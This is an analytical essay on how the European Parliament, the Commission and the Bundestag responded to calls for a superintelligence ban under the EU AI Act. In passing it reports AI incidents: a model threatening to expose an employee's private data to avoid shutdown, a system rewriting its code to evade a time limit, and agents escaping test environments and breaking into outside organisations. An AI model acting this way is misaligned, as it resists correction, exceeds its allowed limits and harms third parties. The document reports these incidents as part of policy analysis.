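I find Fournes more persuasive about the law's design, though he doesn't fully prove his case about its usefulness. The Act could give the AI Office early warning of a superintelligence project and a plausible but untested legal basis for interrupting it, which is more than any Canadian or Australian authority had in mid-2026. But the Act allows development by default and lets the developer make the first judgement about risk. Under a prohibition, the company would break the law as soon as it began training, and officials would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

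A company in Texas could ignore both the Act and an EU-only prohibition as long as it stayed out of Europe. A legislator's objection that an EU ban would not bind American companies therefore applies to the Act as well.

### Adding a ban to Article 5

Article 5 of the Act already prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether this list needs amending and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The review gives campaigners a regular occasion to ask the EU to prohibit superintelligence.

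The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold, but it cannot add a ban by itself. It would have to propose an amendment, which the Parliament and the Council would both have to pass. Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce such a proposal, but a majority of all members can ask the Commission for one. The Commission can decline if it gives reasons. National legislators have even less power to act, because the Act is meant to stop member states from imposing their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless it expressly allows them.

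Most of the AI Act's bans apply to selling an AI system, putting it into service or using it. A ban on superintelligence in the same form would leave training lawful and add little to the Commission's existing power to keep a model off the market. To match the *Statement on Superintelligence*, legislators would have to prohibit development and narrow the Act's exclusions for research. They could do much less about the exclusion for military uses, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

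In November 2025, four weeks after the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out, the European Commission gave legislators a chance to change the Act by proposing a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission was responding mainly to companies and authorities that were struggling to prepare for the rules. It said consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

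The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the core rules for the most capable models as they were in 2024, including the threshold in Article 51, the notification procedure in Article 52 and the Commission's powers in Article 93.

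The package amended Article 5 to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Parliament and the Council agreed on these bans and the rest of the package within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, so a new prohibition can become law quickly when all three institutions want it.

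## How members of the European Parliament answered

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have expressed alarm about powerful AI since spring 2023. They have mostly asked for rules, and several now think the rules they got are too weak. Those who want to go further ask for liability laws, inspections or a treaty. Few, if any, have clearly asked for a prohibition of superintelligence.

### Rules instead of a pause

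In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April The Next Web counted over 26,000 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. That month, while the European Parliament was working out its position on the AI Act, twelve of its members published a reply, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023).

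The twelve members held only 1.7 per cent of Parliament's 705 seats at the time, but they had unusual influence over the answer. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, were leading Parliament's work on the Act. Eight of the others were negotiating it for their political groups, and two had written opinions on it for other committees. The twelve came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

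The 12 members wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" behind the call for a pause but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They did not specify which statements, but one was probably the institute's question about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them. The Next Web quoted the members as finding parts of the letter "unnecessarily alarmist", which is harsher than their published wording.

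They also said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This summary left out the letter's purpose, which was to stop work for six months. Agreeing with it did not commit the 12 MEPs to a pause, and they did not endorse one.

The members instead promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", then the usual name for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Joe Biden to convene a global summit on controlling very powerful AI. They said companies should ensure that they kept control over what they were building. They invited non-democratic countries to "exercise restraint" in pursuing such systems, but asked democratic countries only to reflect on how to govern and support the systems' development.

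The 12 wanted rules for the development of powerful models as well as their use, although the Commission had designed the Act around specific high-risk uses. They largely got what they had asked for when Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024 with a chapter on general-purpose models. Since then, MEPs have been able to answer calls for a pause by pointing to rules already adopted, whereas in 2023 they could only say that rules were coming.

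Von der Leyen, whose Commission would have to propose any EU ban, had accepted much of the campaigners' premise by then. In September 2023 she quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in her annual State of the Union address to Parliament. She evidently did not think that taking the risk of extinction seriously meant stopping development, and most of the MEPs who have spoken about the risk since then seem to agree.

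### The call for red lines

Two of the 12 went further in September 2025. Benifei, who by then co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, signed a call for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its backers launched it at the United Nations General Assembly, a month before the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out.

In *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, Armangau (2025) counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations behind the call. The European signatories included Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Armangau names only two of the 720 sitting MEPs, Benifei and Lagodinsky.

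The call left governments to settle the list of prohibitions in a treaty, which an independent body would oversee. The campaign suggested some basic prohibitions that would stop AI systems from launching nuclear attacks, conducting mass surveillance or impersonating humans. The signatories welcomed the AI Act but thought national and European rules could not control a technology that crosses borders.

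All three examples concern what an AI system does, regardless of how capable it is. A fairly simple system can conduct mass surveillance, so the ban would apply to many systems that nobody considers superintelligent. A company could still lawfully build a superintelligence if it kept the system away from nuclear weapons, did not use it to spy on the public and made it identify itself as a machine. Those conditions would not reassure someone who thinks such a system would escape its developers' control, because the developers could then no longer make it comply with the treaty.

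Negotiation could narrow the gap. The signatories listed the loss of human control over advanced systems as a threat, and governments could in principle agree on a red line against building any system that its developers cannot reliably control. If they enforced it before training, it might amount to a prohibition of superintelligence until the control problem was solved. But Benifei and Lagodinsky could sign without accepting that interpretation. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and presumably most of them did not think they were asking their employers to stop.

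### The meeting of 23 February 2026

MEPs heard a direct request for a pause on 23 February 2026, when Stuart Russell and Maxime Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI spoke at a meeting in the Parliament in Brussels. The account of the meeting comes from PauseAI, which has reason to select remarks that help its cause, so the quotations are probably the most favourable it could find.

Russell told the members that humanity was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control", and that governments' inaction might be remembered as their biggest moral failure ever. He said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeeded in building superintelligence. An MEP who doubted the companies would succeed could accept that estimate and still think extinction unlikely. Russell also said that eight out of ten top AI researchers believed artificial general intelligence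 would lead to a loss of control, but PauseAI's account does not cite a survey for this.

Fournes asked the members to support a pause on developing superintelligence, and argued that Europe could influence other countries. Since nobody has built a superintelligence yet, such a pause is close to a temporary prohibition. His request was narrower than PauseAI's usual demand for a pause on training the most powerful general systems, so it should have been easier to accept.

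PauseAI quotes four MEPs, about 0.6 per cent of the Parliament. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the centre-right European People's Party, thanked Fournes for sharing his worries and called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". He also said, "If we don't regulate the pace of development something terrible might happen." This goes beyond concern, since regulating the pace presumably means sometimes making companies go more slowly than they want. Kolář did not say how much more slowly, or whether any development should stop.

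Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, came closest to what Fournes wanted. She told the meeting that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development". Taken literally, this describes the political situation rather than calling for a moratorium, and a moratorium on all AI development would go well beyond anything PauseAI proposes. She may have meant that she welcomed the momentum. But in the same remarks she said the wake-up call had come from company heads and suggested working with them on a framework, which seems at odds with campaigning to shut down their main project.

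Benifei, one of the Act's two lead negotiators, said that loss of control was a real threat and that "we need to deal with the risk". The remark is good evidence that he did not consider the problem solved, but it does not specify a remedy. He then said the International Monetary Fund had predicted that AI would replace 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. The fund had estimated that AI would affect about that share, and that perhaps half of those workers would benefit.

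Victor Negrescu, a Romanian socialist and one of Parliament's vice-presidents, committed himself to less than the other three members did. He agreed that AI needed a global approach and added that "we can still influence governance structures".

PauseAI claimed in the headline of its account that EU parliamentarians had acknowledged the catastrophic risks of AI. The quotations support that claim, but they do not show that any of the four members agreed to a pause. PauseAI would surely have reported it if one had.

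### A letter that 45 members did sign

In June 2026, Negrescu and 44 other MEPs wrote to Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups, and their letter is more informative than his remark in February. *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States and China as competing for technological leadership, including the possible development of superintelligence. The MEPs compare this to earlier contests for strategic supremacy and warn that Europe is behind in investment, infrastructure and industrial scale.

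A campaigner for prohibition could have written the description of the race, but would have concluded that somebody should stop it, whereas the 45 were mainly worried that Europe was losing. They wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor the technology, strengthen oversight and keep the law up to date. They cited Canada's science and research committee and Australia's Senate inquiry as precedents. They raised autonomous weapons, medical errors and unemployment, but not extinction or the possibility of people losing control of a superintelligence.

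Forty-five MEPs, 6.3 per cent of the Parliament, signed the letter on superintelligence. That is close to the share of Canadian parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's statement at its launch. Five of the signatories were vice-presidents. By group, 16 belonged to the European People's Party, 15 were Socialists and Democrats, nine were liberals, four were members of The Left and one was an independent. The letter asked for a new committee, which is much easier to support than a worldwide ban, particularly for members who might hope to sit on it.

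No comparable list exists for the *Statement on Superintelligence*. None of the 720 sitting MEPs is confirmed as a signatory, although an MEP could have signed without announcing it. ControlAI has built its campaigns around national parliaments, so MEPs have had no equivalent of its Canadian page to make each signature visible. A member who wanted credit for supporting a ban could still have announced it, but nobody did so in the reported debates of 2026.

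### Questions about Mythos

MEPs can put written questions to the Commission, which must answer them. Many of its answers cite the AI Act. Few address superintelligence, mostly because MEPs have asked about other things.

In September 2024 Mathilde Androuët, a French member of the right-wing group Patriots for Europe, was concerned that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act might damage competitiveness. In *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), she wrote that the EU and the United Kingdom together had produced only 2 per cent of the AI patents awarded between 2010 and 2022, against China's 61 per cent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later answered a separate question about bureaucracy with the reassurance that most AI systems escape the Act's main duties (*Parliamentary question*).

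The Commission thus tells members who ask about burdens that the Act is light, and those who ask about danger that it is strong. Both answers can be true, because the Act places its heaviest duties on relatively few systems and models. But a member who hears only the second answer may overestimate how closely AI is monitored.

In the spring of 2026, most members focused on the danger of hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos had found thousands of software security flaws within a short time. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, asked how many officials were working on such models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit had less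 than half the 100 staff that the Code of Practice's safety experts had wanted.

The Commission had also hired outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight, the Irish Times (2026) reported in March. One of them was METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. In the procurement documents, the Commission named loss of control and warned that it could cause "large-scale safety or security threats". Officials were therefore spending money on the campaigners' main worry, though few MEPs were asking about it.

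At another exchange with MEPs, Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that EU rules could cope with openly available models that developers, including Chinese ones, might produce within six to twelve months. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, replied that the EU's cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof". She pointed to the AI Act together with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

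Virkkunen gave the full Parliament a similar answer on 19 May 2026. tportal's *Europarlamentarci upozorili* (MEPs warned) reports that she promised to get the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's directive on network security working as soon as possible. She expected more models like Mythos to reach the market, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

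Members who spoke in that debate mostly wanted Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Sunčana Glavak, a centre-right Croatian member, said Europe had to become more sovereign to respond to security risks. Romana Jerković Kraljić, a Croatian socialist, called systems like Mythos a new weapon of geopolitical power. Milan Uhrík, from the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group, wanted investment in European companies. Marc Botenga, a Belgian member of The Left, complained about EU money going to spyware makers.

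Building a European Mythos is a sensible response to the concern that an American company controls Mythos, but it doesn't address the worry that nobody will control Mythos's successors. If anything, the members' proposals would add another competitor to the race that the campaigners want to stop.

Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian socialist, focused more on supervision. In a plenary debate on AI and security, he praised the EU's AI Act for its protection of fundamental rights, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, but said that the AI Office should become a full European agency with the money and expertise to monitor and control advanced systems. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that he had made the proposal before. Vigenin's answer is a stronger form of the appeal to existing law, because he treats the Act as sound but its enforcement as understaffed.

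### After the agents' intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations. These incidents challenged the Commission's confidence.

In late August, about three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission asked companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for information about their safety practices. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, described what followed in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. By mid-October the Commission was looking into the lab incidents themselves, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

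Von der Leyen returned to the subject in her State of the Union address that September. According to Uuk, she told Parliament that agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and that systems might improve themselves. Campaigners for a ban describe the problem in almost the same way.

Virkkunen has given the clearest official answer to the fear of losing control of AI. In October, at an AI summit in Dublin, she repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. Uuk says that about a month earlier she had said on Finnish television that the Act already prepared Europe for loss-of-control scenarios. Uuk works for the organisation behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the Commission's confidence in its own law.

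Virkkunen's claim is reasonable if it means that the Commission can question and fine OpenAI, but less convincing if it means that the Act would have prevented the break-in. The Act's duties for the most capable models had applied for almost a year by July, and the agents got out anyway. An enforcement action might make companies more careful, which would support her view, but the Commission had not finished one.

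Axel Voss, a German conservative who signed the 2023 letter, no longer shares her confidence. According to Uuk, he has criticised the Commission for failing to keep pace with AI and has said that companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. These complaints concern enforcement, so he could make them without doubting the law itself.

Others thought the law did too little for people harmed by AI. The Commission had proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation, but withdrew it in 2025. Benifei told Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating their victims. A victim would still struggle to prove who was at fault when a system had made its own decisions.

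### The debate of 22 October 2026

Parliament debated the global governance of AI in Strasbourg on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports wide support for cooperation with the United States and China, and several comparisons with nuclear weapons. Members disagreed mainly about how strict Europe should be at home.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who had co-led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, said that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet if they wanted more regulation. She thought Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. She argued that Europe also had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules.

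Members had made this argument possible in 2023, when they offered rules instead of a pause. Kokalari now used the same rules to argue against adding more. She was answering a call for a liability law, not a ban on superintelligence, but anyone who considers the Act a complete rulebook is unlikely to want a ban, which would add far more to it.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had signed the 2023 letter, led the argument for liability. She said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative, and people hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a new act that would cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. It could apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any customer had used the model involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks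 on their own.

Liability would make a careless company pay for a break-in, and that prospect should make it more careful. It works badly for extinction, the campaigners' worst case, because nobody would be left to sue. Like the Act's fines, a claim for damages also might not deter a company that expected to earn trillions.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the liability directive but that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said that the AI Act and the EU's revised law on defective products covered part of the problem. On international cooperation, he listed existing forums such as the G7 and the United Nations' AI summits, and said that the EU wanted to advance work on model evaluation, verification and security.

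Lagodinsky went much further, calling for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" in the tradition of arms control. The treaty would include the United States and China and turn the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for developers, into binding rules. When Kokalari complained about regulation, Lagodinsky cited AI agents that had escaped from their testing environments.

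In 2023 Lagodinsky was one of 12 members who invited other countries to exercise restraint, and three and a half years later he wanted a treaty that would require it of every country. His proposal, as Soares reports it, does not specify what countries would have to refrain from. The term "arms control" suggests limits on what they may build, which could prevent superintelligence if set low enough, but arms control has usually been less ambitious and has let the major powers keep many missiles.

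Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compulsory testing of AI systems before they enter the market, incident reporting and liability rules. PauseAI wants a similar agency, but one whose approval would be required for large training runs, whereas Voss's testing would happen after a system had been built.

Alexandra Geese, another German Green, objected to letting the companies set the rules. Technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", she said, referring to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, wanted a forum to bring together the United States, China and other technological powers.

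Benifei, Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and Voss had all come to regard the existing rules or their enforcement as inadequate. All four had signed the 2023 letter, so they presumably knew what the AI Act contains. Their dissatisfaction is therefore better evidence of a gap in Europe's protection than a campaign group's claims would be. Each of them turned to something other than prohibition, which is evidence against the idea that members who lose faith in the Act will support a ban.

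### A majority for non-proliferation

The most widely supported answer came from a report mostly about how AI affects the EU's institutions. Manolis Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the centre-right, was responsible for the report and presented a draft to Parliament's constitutional affairs committee on 14 April 2026, at a meeting with members of national parliaments. The agenda included a possible international convention on AI, according to the meeting announcement, the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

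Kefalogiannis is one of the few MEPs to have discussed superintelligence by name in the chamber. In a speech published by the Cretan news site ekriti.gr, he described AI as advancing in leaps, from narrow systems to general ones and then to a superintelligence that could surpass humans in every intellectual ability. He recalled that humanity took steps to limit nuclear weapons in 1968, and said AI should not become the last invention people ever need to make.

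He called for an international conference to agree on principles, limits, transparency and accountability. Those limits could include a prohibition, but he did not propose one. His account of the danger was as clear as those most of the Canadian signatories are likely to have heard, but his conclusion was much more cautious.

The committee approved the report around the start of October. According to the Bulgarian site Taralej, the report called for an international agreement on AI, like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, that would safeguard safe development without unnecessarily restricting innovation and competitiveness. The full Parliament then adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The agreement would cover technologies that affect global security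 and society, and the EU would take a leading role.

Most of the resolution deals with elections, the use of AI by EU institutions, new rights for citizens and an "AI observatory" inside Parliament. Many of the 405 may have voted for those parts and paid little attention to the sentence on non-proliferation. The resolution does not bind the Commission or the member states.

The choice of model also matters. The 1968 treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, barred the other members from having them, and promised everyone access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection. A similar AI agreement could let the United States and China build superintelligence as long as they didn't share it. That would stop other countries from getting it, but the campaigners fear that anyone will build it. A stricter agreement is possible, but Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli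 mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* (The European Parliament calls for stricter rules on the use of artificial intelligence) confirms that the adopted text kept the condition about not unduly slowing innovation. That condition would be difficult to reconcile with a prohibition, which would slow the companies trying to build superintelligence.

The size of the vote is still encouraging for campaigners. It was well above the 361 votes Parliament would need to ask the Commission for a ban, and 405 members were willing to compare AI to nuclear weapons, at least in diplomacy. Nobody has yet asked them to vote on whether the EU should prohibit superintelligence.

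## How the Bundestag and other national parliaments in Europe answered

Only one of the 630 members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, is known to have endorsed a prohibition of superintelligence. That is 0.16 per cent of its seats, compared with about 7 per cent of the Canadian Parliament soon after the campaign began there. Some German members had nonetheless become worried by September 2026, when two prominent ones wanted to slow down or temporarily halt new AI. But most of the Bundestag's work on AI has stayed within the EU AI Act, which leaves national parliaments little room for their own rules.

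### One supporter on an unfinished page

Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat whose party governs in coalition with the Christian Democrats, was the only supporter listed on ControlAI's German page in April 2026. ControlAI ran the German campaign with one staff member, as it did the Canadian one.

It is unclear what Mieves agreed to, because the page still named Canada as the country that should negotiate the ban. It also offered legislators a draft bill that ControlAI had presented to "No. 10", the British prime minister's office. The page was probably a draft, since it had the Canadian wording at least a month before ControlAI launched that statement in Canada. Mieves presumably meant to support a version in which Germany would negotiate, but no corrected page or explanation from him has been found.

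If that is what he meant, he was asking his government to lead talks it could not conduct alone. The EU has already legislated on AI models, so it would probably claim a role in negotiating any treaty about them. In September 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI alongside individual countries.

ControlAI's German text mentions neither the EU nor the AI Act. This omission did not matter in the Canadian original, but a member of the Bundestag who signs the German version can expect colleagues to ask why the Act is not enough, which the text does not explain.

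### What the campaigns declared

Organisations that lobby the Bundestag or the federal government generally have to describe their aims in a public register, the Lobbyregister. ControlAI registered its American company there on 19 January 2026. In the register's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (Safe AI development, 2026), ControlAI said it aimed to minimise the risks of powerful AI by building up safety standards and oversight for advanced systems.

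The entry did not mention superintelligence, extinction or a ban. A member who relied on it would have thought ControlAI wanted better regulation, and could have replied that the AI Act already provided standards and oversight. But a new version replaced it in less than nine hours, so it is weak evidence of how ControlAI presented itself to members in the following months.

PauseAI Germany registered nine days later and was much blunter. In its August 2026 entry, the Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), the group still demanded the conditional prohibition it had first registered in January. It also asked for independent safety tests before anyone deploys an advanced system. The group had 101 members in January 2026 and named seven people who lobby for it. For 2025 it declared no spending on lobbying, no paid lobbyists, and no income from donations or membership fees.

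PauseAI has also used a milder text in Germany. Its appeal for the 2026 AI summit called for red lines and binding safety standards, and more than 150 German professors backed it, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (Race to superintelligence). Professors and politicians can support these demands more easily than a ban, and legislators can use them to act on AI without opposing the technology.

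### Thirty questions from the AfD

The Bundestag had received a question about a moratorium before either group registered. In July 2025, Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) put 30 written questions to the government for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition group, in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Risks from autonomous behaviour of AI systems). Parliamentary groups can use this procedure to get written answers, but it does not lead to a vote.

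The AfD members were responding to two experiments. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The members wrote that it had acted to protect itself in 84 per cent of the scenarios. In the other, the "AI Scientist", a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, changed its own code to get round a time limit its developers had set. Connor Leahy later used similar test results to warn Canadian senators about loss of control. The AfD members concluded more modestly that such systems could strain existing law and endanger fundamental rights such as privacy, and they did not mention extinction.

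They also overstated what the AI Act covers, writing that systems able to rewrite their own code typically count as high-risk or are even prohibited by Article 5. Article 5 does not prohibit self-modification, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for.

But several of their questions went beyond the Act. They asked whether the government planned a law against models changing code on their own authority, and whether systems with human-like autonomy would need a special licence. In Question 27, they asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on developing AI that could modify itself, until comprehensive legal and ethical frameworks existed.

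This was three months before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and both proposals would have stopped development until a condition was met. The moratorium would have lasted until governments had written the rules, whereas the statement's prohibition would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. The moratorium also had a different target, programs that can edit their own code. Even a fairly weak program can do this, so the moratorium would have covered many systems that nobody considers superintelligent. It might also have missed a superintelligence that human engineers had built without that ability.

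### The government's reply

The federal government answered the moratorium question together with three others on 21 July. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung, 2025) describes the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the extra duties for models with systemic risk, and the role of the Commission's AI Office, which must also watch for unforeseen risks. The government said it planned no national rules for AI models alongside this "comprehensive" EU regulation.

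The government effectively said no, although it never said that a moratorium would be unnecessary or harmful. Its legal point was sound, because the Act restricts what member states can impose on developers. But Germany could have argued for a moratorium in Brussels or in treaty negotiations, and the government considered neither option in its reply.

The government also relied on the Act for most of its other answers about controlling AI, sometimes without answering the question. Asked about a special licence for autonomous systems, it wrote that a forthcoming law would decide which German authorities supervised AI systems. The members had also asked about compulsory "sandboxing" of experimental AI, meaning the confinement of a system so that it could not spread. The government replied that the Act regulates *Reallabore*, or regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under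 official supervision. These are useful for start-ups but not designed to contain a system that tries to get out, as OpenAI's agents did a year later.

The German government gave a clear answer when asked whether independent ethics commissions would analyse the risks of new models before they were approved. It said that general-purpose models need no approval. Developers only have to notify the European Commission of models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice provides for outside evaluations of those models. Campaigners who say that the AI Act allows development by default could cite this answer.

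The German government cited the Act against self-modifying AI, but it placed most of the AI projects it funds under the Act's research exemptions, so the Act mostly did not apply to them. The exemptions are probably harmless for the typical German research project, but citing the Act was a poor answer to members who were asking about experiments.

The German government wrote in its reply that no binding international regulation of AI existed yet. It called the Council of Europe's convention the first AI standard binding under international law, and said that the principles in non-binding declarations could later become law. It wanted international rules that promoted innovation while keeping AI safe and centred on people. A treaty to stop some kinds of development would have been a large departure from that position, and nothing in the reply suggests that ministers had discussed one.

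The government had no further information about the Claude tests either. It said it learned about the capabilities and risks of such models from sources including the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that came out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. It had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI. A further €50 million a year went to five university AI centres, which also do some of this research.

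The AfD's questions should not count as support for a moratorium, because a party can ask whether the government is considering a measure without committing itself to anything. A motion does set out what a party wants, and in June 2026 the Bundestag debated an AfD motion for a national push to put Germany at the top of the digital world (Hausding, 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* [Motions on artificial intelligence under debate]). In October the party submitted another set of written questions about AI's dangers, prompted by the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to find flaws in software (Bundestag, 2026, *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* [AfD asks about risks and limits of large AI language models]).

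### The Greens before the summer of 2026

The Greens, who hold 85 seats in opposition, have moved further than any other group in the Bundestag. On 21 October 2025, the day before the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out, they introduced *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Enabling trustworthy artificial intelligence), a motion on implementing the AI Act (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025). In it, they called the Act a pioneering legal framework and said they wanted Germany to apply it faster.

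Their next large motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Making Europe a location for AI) of 2 July 2026, dealt mainly with the economy and did not mention superintelligence (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026). The immediate cause was an American decision in June to put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which had cut off foreign users. The Greens called this a wake-up call and demanded "AI made in Europe", with at least €100 billion of EU money over the coming years for AI and the digital technologies and infrastructure it needs.

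In their motion, the Greens treated the AI Act as the main safeguard. They wanted the government to implement it quickly and practically, with strong and independent supervisory authorities, and argued that a clear legal framework could become a competitive advantage. The government had also treated the Act as the answer to questions about the safety of models.

One part of the motion would fit well with a ban on superintelligence, though the Greens did not make the connection. They argued that Germany's success did not depend only on competing to build larger models, and that its best prospects lay in smaller, specialised ones for industry. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI would restrict such models. A German legislator who accepted this argument would have less to lose from a prohibition than an American legislator whose constituents work for OpenAI.

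### The debate of 25 September 2026

By September the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach had changed the discussion. The Greens requested a debate on controlling AI for 25 September, and speakers from several groups thanked them, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) (AI debate in the Bundestag). The debate was an *Aktuelle Stunde*, a short topical debate that ends without a vote.

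Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat and former health minister, came closest to the campaigners' position. He called for slower development of new AI models, arguing that AI would do most AI development within two years at the latest. dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* reports that he also wanted Germany to catch up in building its own AI, to avoid a "brutal dependency" on others.

The two demands are compatible if Germany only builds what foreign companies already have while those companies slow down, but they would conflict if Germany tried to join the leading developers. Lauterbach wants to slow down for essentially the reason Leahy gave in Ottawa for a ban, that AI systems will soon be producing their own successors. Slowing down is a weaker remedy than a ban, because it still ends in superintelligence if nobody learns to recognise when to stop.

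Franziska Brantner, co-leader of the Greens, wanted rules on liability and supervisors who could deal with the companies as equals. She too warned that a country without the technology remains dependent. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat and junior minister for digital affairs, wanted global safety standards but thought the priority should be to make founding AI companies easier. He pointed to Germany's new AI safety institute, which did not yet have a director.

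Tobias Ebenberger of the AfD, who had signed the questions of July 2025, said that nobody could want an artificial superintelligence that had made itself independent. The companies trying to build superintelligence would agree, since they say they intend to keep control of it. Ebenberger objected to loss of control rather than to superintelligence itself, and dpa-AFX reports no proposal for preventing either.

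Sonja Lemke of The Left spoke about paying authors whose work companies use to train AI. In March her group had introduced a motion by Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026), *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Taking the societal risks of AI applications seriously). As its title suggests, the motion deals with how people use AI.

### Von Notz's moratorium and the Greens' new motion

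The strongest demand by a member of the Bundestag in September came in a guest article for the news site T-Online. Konstantin von Notz, deputy leader of the Greens' parliamentary group, wrote it with Jörn Pohl, who runs his office, in response to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen* (Von Notz calls for moratorium on new AI applications) quotes them as writing that, because time was short, there was hardly any way around a moratorium on new AI applications.

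Von Notz had signed both of his group's earlier motions, but his tone had changed strikingly. He wrote that humanity was standing on a cliff and looking into the abyss, and that its survival should not depend on the goodwill of "a handful of tech oligarchs". He and Pohl wanted international minimum rules as soon as possible, a body to monitor compliance, and closer supervision of AI laboratories. They thought only the United Nations could currently coordinate this.

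A moratorium on new AI *applications* is an odd remedy for this danger. Taken literally, it would stop a hospital from introducing software that reads X-rays but let a laboratory keep training a more powerful model as long as it did not turn the model into a product. Von Notz probably meant something closer to a pause on the most advanced systems, since he was worried about human survival and wanted supervision of the laboratories. Even that would be a pause, and he set no condition for ending it, so his article does not endorse the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

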